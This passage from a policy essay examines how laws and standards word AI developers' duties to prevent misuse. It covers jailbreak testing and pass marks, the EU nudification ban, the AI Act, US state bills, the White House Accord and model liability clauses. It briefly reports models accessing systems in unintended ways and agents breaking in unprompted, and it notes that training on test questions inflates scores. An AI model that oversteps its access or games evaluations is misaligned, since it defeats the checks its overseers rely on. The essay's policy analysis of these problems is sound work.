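An AI developer can get a misleading score without cheating. If it trains a model to refuse the test questions, the model may learn to refuse those questions more reliably than other requests that pose the same danger. China's standard almost encourages this, since it suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again, and does not require the official assessment to use different questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that sensibly scores models on harmless requests as well as harmful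 ones. But four of the index's five parts are public evaluations, so developers can train on them.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, and takes its attacks from public competitions. Secrecy creates a legal problem, because a developer that could lose its right to sell a model over a test result would want to see the questions and contest the marking. A regulator could show the developer the questions after the result and then retire them, but it would have to keep writing new ones.

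### When the attackers improve

Ordinary questions also don't measure how well a model resists deliberate attacks. When MLCommons added jailbreaks to its test questions, 35 of 39 text models got a lower grade than they had without them. China's standard bases its figures on a bank of questions and deals with deliberate attacks separately, through a duty to monitor for them that has no pass mark.

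Adding a fixed set of known jailbreaks to the test helps only for a while, because developers will block those and attackers will move on. Renewing the questions every month is a good start, but the attack methods need to be renewed too. A pass should also expire after a set period or when the developer makes a major change to the model or its safeguards.

Independent attackers are the best source of new methods, provided the developer doesn't choose them or control what they publish. Companies' own policies aren't yet a substitute. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack both numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

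A law would also have to specify how many attempts the pass mark covers. In November, Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of breaking the safeguards on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. With a 95% pass mark for single attempts, the first model would fail and the second would pass. But if attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 12 attempts on the first model and about 50 on the second.

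### Measuring the attacker's effort

It may be better to measure how much work a break-in takes. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, has long rated burglary-resistant safes this way. A TL-15 safe must withstand 15 minutes of attack by skilled testers with common tools, and a TL-30 safe must withstand 30 minutes. The ratings don't imply that a safe is impossible to open. Buyers can choose a rating to match their alarm system and the time the police need to arrive.

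For AI, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* already ranks models by what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. A statute could let a model pass only if a team with stated skills and a stated budget fails to find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons within a month. This test would account for an attacker's persistence, which a failure rate per question leaves out, and a regulator could raise the required effort as attackers' tools improve.

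The cost is still an estimate, because it depends on which team does the work and how long it has. AI agents also make the attackers' work cheaper, so a budget that achieved little in 2026 may achieve a great deal in 2027. The regulator would have to let the testers use the best automated tools available, or the result would be out of date immediately.

A jailbreak can spread, whereas burglars have to break into each safe separately. The first attacker may spend a month and $100,000 finding a jailbreak, but everybody who reads about it afterwards can use it for free. A score based on attack cost is therefore valid only until a working jailbreak becomes public. The developer then needs to find and block it quickly, however well the model scored.

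## How do current AI laws word the duty?

European and American legislators use words such as "reasonable", "adequate" and "acceptable", or hold developers to standards the developers write themselves. They have mostly avoided percentages like China's. The most detailed wording is in a clause the European Union adopted in 2026, after users of a chatbot made thousands of fake nude images. The clause has applied only since December 2, so its meaning is still largely unsettled.

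### From Grok to a ban

Early in 2026 Grok, the chatbot on X, let users generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). X blocked this after an international outcry. The European Commission and Ofcom opened cases, and the law firm Paul, Weiss also lists formal investigations by the Irish Data Protection Commission and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, did not yet prohibit companies from selling an image generator that would produce such images.

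In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, mainly to simplify it, but included nothing on the subject. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the member states and the European Parliament each added a ban in March 2026, then agreed on a text more detailed than either version. Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

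### What the clause requires

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. Article 5(1a) limits when the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, breaks the ban. If the system is intended to make such images, the provider can't use its filters as a defense. An authority has to establish more to show that the provider of a general image generator broke the ban.

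The prohibited image must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". After Grok, hardly any provider of an image generator could call it unforeseeable. "Reproducible" is harder to apply. It presumably excludes an image that nobody can obtain again, but image generators work partly at random, and the same prompt may fail many times before it succeeds. The clause sets no number of attempts, and a regulator could reasonably call an image reproducible even if the prompt works only once in 50 attempts, because trying again takes almost no effort.

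The outcome must also be possible without "significant technical modification". A user who types a clever prompt modifies nothing, so jailbreaks count. Retraining a model on thousands of explicit pictures is probably significant. Open-source image programs are harder to classify because a user may be able to remove a filter by changing a line of code, or download a small add-on that somebody else trained. Either change takes little effort but has a substantial effect, and the clause leaves unclear which of the two determines whether a modification is "significant".

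Even then, the system is banned only if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" the images, taking foreseeable misuse into account. This wording covers both the provider's conduct ("reasonable") and the result ("reliably prevent"). "Reliably" is weaker than "always", so one prohibited image should not prove a breach, but a simple method of producing such images that works most of the time probably would.

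The safeguards must also correct observed or reported misuse. Under a literal reading, a provider with an excellent filter but no way to act on complaints would be in breach. This part of the duty lasts as long as the provider offers the system.

Deployers, the Act's term for businesses and other users that operate somebody else's system, break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making such images, so a deployer that makes one by accident does not break it.

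### Where the tests conflict

Recital 12 of the new law lists possible safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection. The safeguards should be reasonable for the specific system, and they count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited images.

This sentence combines three standards that usually, but not always, lead to the same answer. The best filters on the market might still let too many images through. A provider that used them would match the state of the art but could not show the required effect, and might have to withdraw the feature until somebody invented a better filter. A small company might find the best filters unreasonably expensive. Another company might refuse to generate any picture of a person. That would certainly work,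 but few engineers would call it state of the art. The company should still be safe, because the recital describes measures that count as adequate without stating that all others are inadequate.

The recital is also more lenient than the article, since it is easier to "sufficiently reduce" something than to "reliably prevent" it. EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it, so a provider that relied on the softer wording would be taking a risk. The phrase "in each specific case" could refer to each AI system, which would give the provider a duty of conduct, or to each attempt to make an image, which would bring the duty close to a guarantee. The first reading fits better because the same recital adjusts the safeguards to the kind of system and the way the provider released it.

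A regulator arguing for the stricter reading could point to Article 4 of the AI Act. It used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The new version requires only measures to support this, and adds that companies need not "guarantee any specific level" of knowledge. The legislators therefore knew how to disclaim a guarantee, and they did not do so in the Act's ban. Recital 12 still seems better evidence of what they meant by the ban, since they wrote it for that clause.

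A provider that must demonstrate an effect has to test for it. This is a serious problem with child sexual abuse material because making it is generally a crime, even for a tester. Recital 13 allows for such testing, but only where national law provides a defence, so a company may be able to gather the evidence lawfully in only some member states.

The clause doesn't limit overblocking. Recital 12 lists images that remain lawful, such as medical simulations, virtual clothes fitting, and nude art that doesn't realistically depict an identifiable person. But a provider that blocks all of them doesn't violate the ban, while one that blocks too little can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). By contrast, the EU's copyright directive prohibits platforms from blocking lawful uploads.

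### Who enforces the ban

The clause does not state who must prove that safeguards were inadequate. An authority must find an infringement before it can impose a fine, so the burden of proof appears to start with the authority. The word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider without test results will still have a weak case.

The Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over providers that built both the system and the underlying model, and over systems that form part of a very large platform. Grok seems to meet both conditions. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. It can also make a company's own commitments legally binding. This may be its most useful power, because a promise to screen every uploaded photograph is much easier to enforce than a duty to have adequate safeguards.

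National authorities deal with most other providers, including those that build a nudification app on someone else's model. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement, The Brussels Times reported. The ban may therefore be weakest against small apps, its most obvious targets.

### Acceptable risk, and marking what AI makes

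Article 9 of the AI Act words the duty differently for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or control medical devices. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the remaining risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". "Technically feasible" takes no account of cost, so the wording is stricter than the British "reasonably practicable", though a court would probably require some proportion between cost and risk.

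Article 9 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice the provider decides first, and an authority or outside assessor may later disagree. The article sets no numerical limit for an acceptable risk of injury, and it is hard to see how it could set one for discrimination, since unlawful discrimination stays unlawful even if a company decides that only a little of it remains. The level of acceptable risk should also fall over time, because a risk that nobody can reduce in 2028 may be easy to reduce in 2030.

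Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave, and the technical solutions used must be appropriate to the risks. A jailbreak of such a system could be evidence that its provider breached Article 15, but would not prove it by itself.

Neither article applies yet. The 2026 law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had wanted the date to depend on whether technical standards were ready. Paul, Weiss points out that the fixed dates will apply even if the standards are not ready, in which case providers would have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means.

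Article 50(2) separates the two kinds of duty more clearly than the new ban does. Providers of generative AI must ensure that their systems' output carries a machine-readable mark showing that AI made it. This is a duty of result, over something the provider controls. The marking technique must be effective, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account costs and the state of the art. A provider that fails to mark its images is therefore in breach, but it may not be if someone else removes the mark. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission's guidelines suggest that no single marking technique will be enough.

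Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and is the important provision for the dangers that worry governments most. A chatbot that helps somebody make a biological weapon is not normally a high-risk system under Article 9, because that category depends on the provider's intended use. Under Article 55, developers must test their models with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks, and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but the article does not state how far they must mitigate them. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines under it since August 2026.

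A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 supplies some of the missing detail. Developers that sign it promise to define in advance which risks they will accept, to leave a safety margin, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Their safeguards must be robust enough to withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. A developer that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission that it complies with the law in some other adequate way. The code sets no common limit on risk, so each developer still sets its own, and the Commission judges whether that limit is good enough.

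### American states

California nearly enacted a general duty of care in SB 1047. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harms, such as mass deaths from a chemical weapon. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance", which sounds more like a promise about the outcome. The bill's sponsor replaced that wording after developers objected.

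Under SB 1047, courts would also have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, and whether it was better or worse than the plans of comparable developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because he thought its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later he signed SB 53, which avoids the question of what is reasonable. Since January 2026, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have had to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company handles catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million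 for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

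California also nearly adopted a standard stricter than reasonable care. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversations. Every developer can foresee that its safeguards will sometimes fail, so hardly any chatbot would have qualified. The EU's new ban also depends on foreseeability but, unlike AB 1064, still lets a provider with good enough safeguards sell its system.

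Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025 because it might have led to a total ban on minors using these chatbots. On the same day he signed SB 243, which requires companies to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and to take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit material for minors. One harmful answer to a child does not necessarily violate SB 243, but under AB 1064 it would have been strong evidence that the company should never have offered the chatbot.

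### When the developer writes its own standard

Evidence that a company followed its own standard doesn't show that the standard was good. Suppose one company promises in its framework to test every model against 500 known jailbreaks each month, and misses a month. A second company promises "appropriate testing" and does very little. Somebody then jailbreaks both models. Under a law like SB 53, the first company has clearly failed to comply with its framework, while the second can argue that it did what it promised.

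SB 53 limits this problem in a few ways. The framework must cover a list of subjects, including how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and uses outside evaluators. The company must publish and justify any important change within 30 days, and must not make misleading statements about whether it complies. It would also embarrass itself in front of customers and journalists if it published a framework that committed it to nothing. But none of this sets a minimum level of protection. SB 1047 would at least have let a court compare one company's plan with another's.

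A standard that a company writes for itself is more useful as evidence against that company in other cases, such as California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Independent audits would strengthen this evidence, but an auditor who checks a company against its own standard can establish only whether the company follows it.

The fines are also small. For a company at SB 53's revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. Paying might cost a developer less than delaying a release, unless it expects the attorney general to count many violations.

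### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection in the two-page document. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that oversees this work and makes sure the company fixes problems.

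The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Taken literally, this is a duty of result, and three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models did roughly that. They could sign the Accord because it creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

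| Instrument | Key wording | Type of duty | Who proves it | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1a) | "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" prohibited images | Conduct, judged partly by results | Apparently the authority, but the provider needs test results | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (postponed) | residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" | Conduct | Provider must document compliance; authority must find a breach | €15 million or 3% |
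| EU AI Act, Article 15 (postponed) | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Conduct | As for Article 9 | €15 million or 3% |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | robust and reliable marking "as far as this is technically feasible" | Result for adding the mark, conduct for its quality | Authority | €15 million or 3% |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | Conduct | Commission, but a developer outside the code must show adequate alternatives | €15 million or 3% |
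| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" | Conduct | Attorney general | For a first violation, 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training |
| California SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework | Conduct, at a level the developer chooses | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| California AB 1064 (vetoed) | "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms | Close to a duty of result | Attorney general, or an injured child who sues | Never took effect |
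| White House Accord | models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | Result, but not legally binding | External auditor chosen by the company | None |

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), who works on technology policy at the Cato Institute, is more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, he sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

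It may have some legal effect before then. American consumer protection law forbids companies from misleading customers, so a company that advertised its compliance without having the promised controls could face a claim. A court would first have to decide what the company had promised. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This is another standard that companies write for themselves, because the designers decide what they intend.

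On December 3, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the Accord's main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies have until the end of December to hire external auditors. Reuters gives January 31, 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. The companies must choose their auditors about a month before the deadline for deciding what the auditors will check. The auditors could help write the standards during that month, which would bring in outside expertise, but they would then audit the companies against rules the two groups had negotiated together.

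## How could a safeguard clause be drafted?

A statute can settle more in advance than the White House Accord did, but its drafter has to make several separate choices, and a mistake in one can make the others ineffective.

### The choices

The drafter first has to define the harm, either by outcome, as California does with its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or by what the model provides, such as usable instructions for growing a pathogen. A definition based on the model's answers is easier to enforce because testers can check answers before anyone gets hurt. The definition should also state how much the model must add to what people can already find, or a developer could break the law when its model repeats information from a chemistry textbook.

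A clause's verbs determine whether it requires conduct or a result. "Test", "record" and "report" need no qualifier. "Prevent" does, but preferably only one, because using more risks the kind of conflict found in the EU's ban on nudification tools.

The clause could compare safeguards with what a prudent developer would use, the best product on the market, the latest research or a required test score. It also needs to state the date on which that standard is set. Suppose a company releases a model in June, a jailbreak causes damage the following March, and the case reaches court three years later. The court could judge the safeguards by what was available in June, in March or at the trial. March makes most sense for a hosted model, because the developer can keep updating it. If the clause excuses what is not feasible, as several encryption laws do, it should name who decides what is feasible.

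A drafter can split the burden of proof. The regulator or claimant would show that the model gave prohibited help, and the developer would have to show that its safeguards met the benchmark. In a criminal case, the prosecution should prove both the prohibited help and the safeguards' failure to meet the benchmark.

Germany's NetzDG reserved fines for systemic failures, but a drafter can't define "systemic" for AI by counting errors. CNAS suggests judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it keeps working through a long conversation or an extended agent task, how dangerous the content is, and how many people can obtain it. A clause could treat a single jailbreak as a breach if it works across a whole field and gives seriously dangerous help that people can't get elsewhere. The clause could grade jailbreaks on the industry's severity scale if an independent party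 did the scoring.

A limit on overblocking should apply to each field separately. An average over all traffic could have hidden Fable 5's early overblocking in biology, because most people ask about other things.

After a failure, the developer may have to detect misuse, report it, fix the weakness or withdraw the capability. The clause must specify when each deadline starts. If a deadline starts when the developer confirms a jailbreak, the developer can gain time by confirming it slowly, so it is better to start when the developer receives a report detailed enough to reproduce the problem. Reporting duties can also apply before anyone suffers harm. According to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July, has four triggers for a critical safety incident, three of which require no harm.

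Finally, someone has to update the benchmark. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet developers every month to judge whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), offers to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not want to mandate them itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in urging Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the group complains that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. That is a good reason not to let developers change the benchmark alone, though any agency will need their engineers' advice. The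 statute could require the agency to publish each change in advance, with its reasons and the date it takes effect.

### Two invented cases

In both cases, the developer runs the model on its own servers.

In the clinic case, a student finds a prompt that makes the model write attack code for one old flaw in a database program. Similar code has been on public websites for two years. The student uses the model's version to wipe a clinic's records, which costs the clinic $200,000.

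In the hospital case, a criminal gang finds a universal jailbreak for hacking requests. The gang uses the model to find unknown flaws in software that 30 hospitals share, then shuts the hospitals down, causing 12 deaths. An outside researcher sent the developer a working copy of the same jailbreak six days before the attack.

The student and the gang are legally responsible under any of the clauses below, but the student can't pay and nobody can find the gang.

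### Reasonable care

> *Illustration.* A developer must take reasonable care to prevent its model from materially helping anyone carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Help is material if the attacker could not readily have obtained it elsewhere. A court must weigh the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of further precautions, including the burden on legitimate users. One harmful answer does not by itself prove a breach. The developer must block a universal jailbreak, or switch off the capability it unlocks, within 72 hours of receiving a report that allows it to reproduce the jailbreak. The claimant or regulator must prove the breach.

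The clinic would lose because it would have to prove both that the developer left out a worthwhile precaution and that the student could not readily have found the code elsewhere. It could not prove the second point, since the code had been on public websites for two years. The developer would probably add the prompt to its tests and change little else.

The families of the hospital patients have an easier task than most negligence claimants. They need to prove when the developer received the researcher's report, that the jailbreak still worked 72 hours later, and that the gang used it in the attack. Without that report, the families would have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take, and a developer that had tested thoroughly might not be liable for the 12 deaths.

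A developer under this clause would staff its reporting desk at weekends and build a switch that turns off help with hacking without taking down the whole model. It might also make itself hard to contact, since the deadline starts only when a report arrives. The drafter should therefore require a public reporting channel.

### State of the art

> *Illustration.* A developer's safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber attacks must perform as well, within the margin of error, as the best safeguards in commercial use on comparable models 90 days earlier. A safeguard that refuses more than 2% of legitimate requests in any field tested does not count, either for the developer or for the comparison. The regulator must publish the test methods and renew the attacks used in testing every three months. The developer must use results from a tester that the regulator chooses to prove compliance.

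The student's prompt would hardly matter here, because the regulator looks at results across a whole test. A developer with poor results is in breach even if nobody has misused its model.

In the hospital case, a developer with the best test results would have complied with the clause even though it left a working jailbreak open for six days. The clause doesn't require developers to do anything after a failure, which is easy to overlook because a comparison between products looks complete. It also doesn't mention victims. American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence or as evidence of it, so the families could use a failed test. They would still have to prove that better safeguards would have stopped the gang.

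This developer would copy or buy its competitors' best defences and loosen filters that block too many legitimate requests. It would spend less on dangers that the regulator doesn't test for.

### Strict liability with a defence

A clause could require a developer to compensate for death, injury, or damage to property or data caused by a chemical, biological or cyber attack that its model helped. The claimant would have to prove the harm and the model's help, but not fault or a defect. The developer would not be liable if it proved that the attacker could have done the same harm, with about the same time and skill, without any AI model.

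The clinic now has a real chance of winning. If the student was a competent programmer, the public websites should be enough for the developer's defence. But if the student couldn't program, and the model adapted the code to the clinic's server step by step, the developer might owe the full $200,000, because that help wasn't publicly available.

In the hospital case, the developer would have to pay however good its tests were, with or without the researcher's report. The families would still have to prove that the gang used this model. The evidence is in the developer's logs, so the statute would need a disclosure rule like the one in the new European product liability directive.

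To limit its exposure, the developer might offer advanced hacking help only to vetted users. It might also refuse to give beginners working code, which would hurt students, and this clause doesn't prevent that.

The defence excludes other AI models from the comparison because otherwise four developers with weak safeguards could each defend themselves by pointing to the other three, and the victims would get nothing from any of them.

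### Fines for carelessness, compensation without it

A legislature could use the care clause for fines and the strict clause for compensation. If no researcher had warned the developer before the hospital attack, the regulator might have no reason to fine it, but the families would still receive compensation.

The closest American proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability rule would fit the Hugging Face attack, in which no user told the agents to break in. It fits a jailbreak less well, because the gang intends what the model does, and a court would have to decide whose intention counts.

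Strict liability can make a careful developer pay for somebody else's crime, but the victims could do even less to prevent that crime, and the developer can include the risk in its prices. Strict liability can also encourage overblocking, even when the regulator is satisfied with the developer's safeguards, so the regulatory half of the law needs to limit overblocking. The compensation half needs insurance or an industry fund for damage the developer can't pay for, and a sentence stating that regulatory compliance is no defence.

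A federal law must also settle whether claims under state law survive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have restricted state legislation for three years. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, and their draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The SAFE AI Act and its two main rivals do not override stronger state laws. If Congress replaced state liability rules without providing its own compensation, victims could end up with less than they have now.

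In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also proposes a combination. It includes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would need a qualifier, and a framework of digital rights and remedies.

### Stricter duties for graver harms

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wants the required safeguards to depend on how dangerous the model is. Targeted News Service carried his announcement of *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) on November 17. Under his plan, the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set safeguards for each level. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal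 examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models, as they do at large banks.

Kelly's examples are the government's nuclear hazard categories and its biosafety levels for laboratories. An inspector can measure the quantity of radioactive material, but a model's hazard can change overnight when somebody finds a jailbreak or connects the model to new tools. The agencies would therefore have to reclassify models after release. They would probably assign a separate level for each field, so that a model with strong hacking skills would not also need strict biology filters.

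The framework does not specify whether a developer must install the listed safeguards or make sure they work. Its civil liability provision covers companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warnings or misrepresent their systems, but it appears under the heading on defence AI. The clinic would probably gain nothing from it. The hospital patients' families might argue that six days of inaction was reckless, if the provision applied to civilian models.

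### Safe harbours for audited developers

An early version of California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could have used the certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The attraction is that, before any accident, specialists tell the developer what care is required. Fathom, which supports private verification, wants experts to keep updating the standard, but also wants injured people to still be able to take their claims to court.

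The clause's effect depends heavily on how much protection a certificate gives. If a certificate were a complete defence, the developer in the hospital case could ignore the researcher's report and owe nothing. If the certificate created only a presumption of reasonable care, the families could use the report to rebut that presumption. A legislature could also protect certified developers only from punitive damages, so that they would still have to compensate their victims.

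Later federal proposals use similar auditors but make them compulsory for the largest companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, and every very large developer would have to hire one to judge whether its safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so an unresolved breach would soon cost far more than under California's SB 53. But Hashim and colleagues point out that the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards, which leaves the auditors a lot of freedom to decide what "acceptable" means.

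A developer that hires its own auditor can also replace it. With so few frontier developers, an auditor might depend on one or two clients for most of its income and be reluctant to fail them. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a lenient audit because, according to Brundage (2026), they lack reliable ways to check developers' safety claims. The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report each year on whether auditors remain independent. Those reports would reveal a problem, but having a regulator assign and rotate auditors would be more likely to prevent one. The statute could also make auditors liable for careless certificates and suspend a developer's protection if the developer misses a deadline to fix a jailbreak.

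The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators wouldn't depend on the company for fees, but they might hope to work there later, so the legislature would need to impose a waiting period before the company could hire them.

### A power to halt a release

Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice in June and no published test to meet. The Atlantic Council wants the public criteria to include a severity threshold and to state which capabilities trigger a review, how much notice the company gets, and how it can appeal. Under its proposal, CAISI would review safety, and the bureau that runs export controls could restrict a model only after CAISI issued a written finding. Officials who wanted a model off the market would then need technical staff to agree, although both bodies answer to the Commerce Secretary.

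Its proposed test for an emergency order is broad, ongoing harm. The hospital case would not have met that test the day before the attack, because nobody had been harmed yet. A statute could also allow an order when a jailbreak gives serious help in causing harm and the developer has not fixed it by the deadline. Before release, failing a published test could be enough for an order.

A halt can cover just part of a model. CNAS lists milder responses, from patching the jailbreak to limiting access to verified users, and a clause could require the regulator to choose the mildest one that works. In the clinic case, that would be a patch at most. In the hospital case, the regulator could order the developer to switch off help with hacking and leave the rest of the model running. The appeal must also be fast, since a model may be out of date by the end of a six-month court case.

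American bills assign this power differently. Representative Ted Lieu's proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. When a model needs approval, an agency can block it by not making a decision, so the law needs a deadline for decisions.

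The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI advances so quickly. The delay could also let the secretary halt models before the government's safety standards took effect, much as in June, unless the emergency power had its own criteria.

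The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to enforcement. Compulsory reporting would partly solve this. The law could also bar the regulator from using a report as evidence of a breach if the developer made it promptly, while still allowing a penalty if the developer then failed to fix the problem.

### Copies that nobody can recall

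All three model clauses assume that the developer still controls the model. If the developer in the hospital case had published the weights, it could release a corrected version after the researcher's report, but the gang would still have the old one. Under the care clause, the developer would be in breach after 72 hours whatever it did. Exempting all published models would give a developer that could not secure its model a reason to publish it.

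Under the state-of-the-art clause, copies of a model would still be tested against new attacks even though the developer can't update them. The strict clause would make the developer liable indefinitely, even for copies from which other people had removed the safeguards. Many claims under the strict clause would fail, because a gang that runs a model on its own computers leaves no logs with the developer.

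It makes more sense to attach the main duty to the decision to publish a model's weights. The British committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among ten gaps in the country's AI rules. A clause could require the developer to remove the model's refusal training, test the resulting version, and publish the weights only if that version gives no material help with the listed attacks.

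Whether a model adds "material" risk then depends on what it is compared with. If the comparison includes earlier open-weight models, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still seem to add little. Excluding those models may lead the law to forbid a model whose abilities are already available to everyone, which would not improve safety. The drafter could require comparison with the models available on a stated date and let the regulator change that date only after publishing its reasons.

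After a model is published, the clause could place duties on whoever runs it for other people. A cloud company can filter requests, monitor accounts and respond to a jailbreak report within 72 hours. The original developer would have to warn these companies and, where possible, give them a corrected version. These duties would not stop criminals who run the model on their own hardware.

Hosts may also be the only companies a court can reach. The British committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control afterwards. Some of these developers are working on voluntary rules. Staff from Z.AI, a Chinese developer, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, helped write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A foreign court can't enforce a voluntary framework directly, but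 a government could refuse to buy services built on models whose developers don't follow one.
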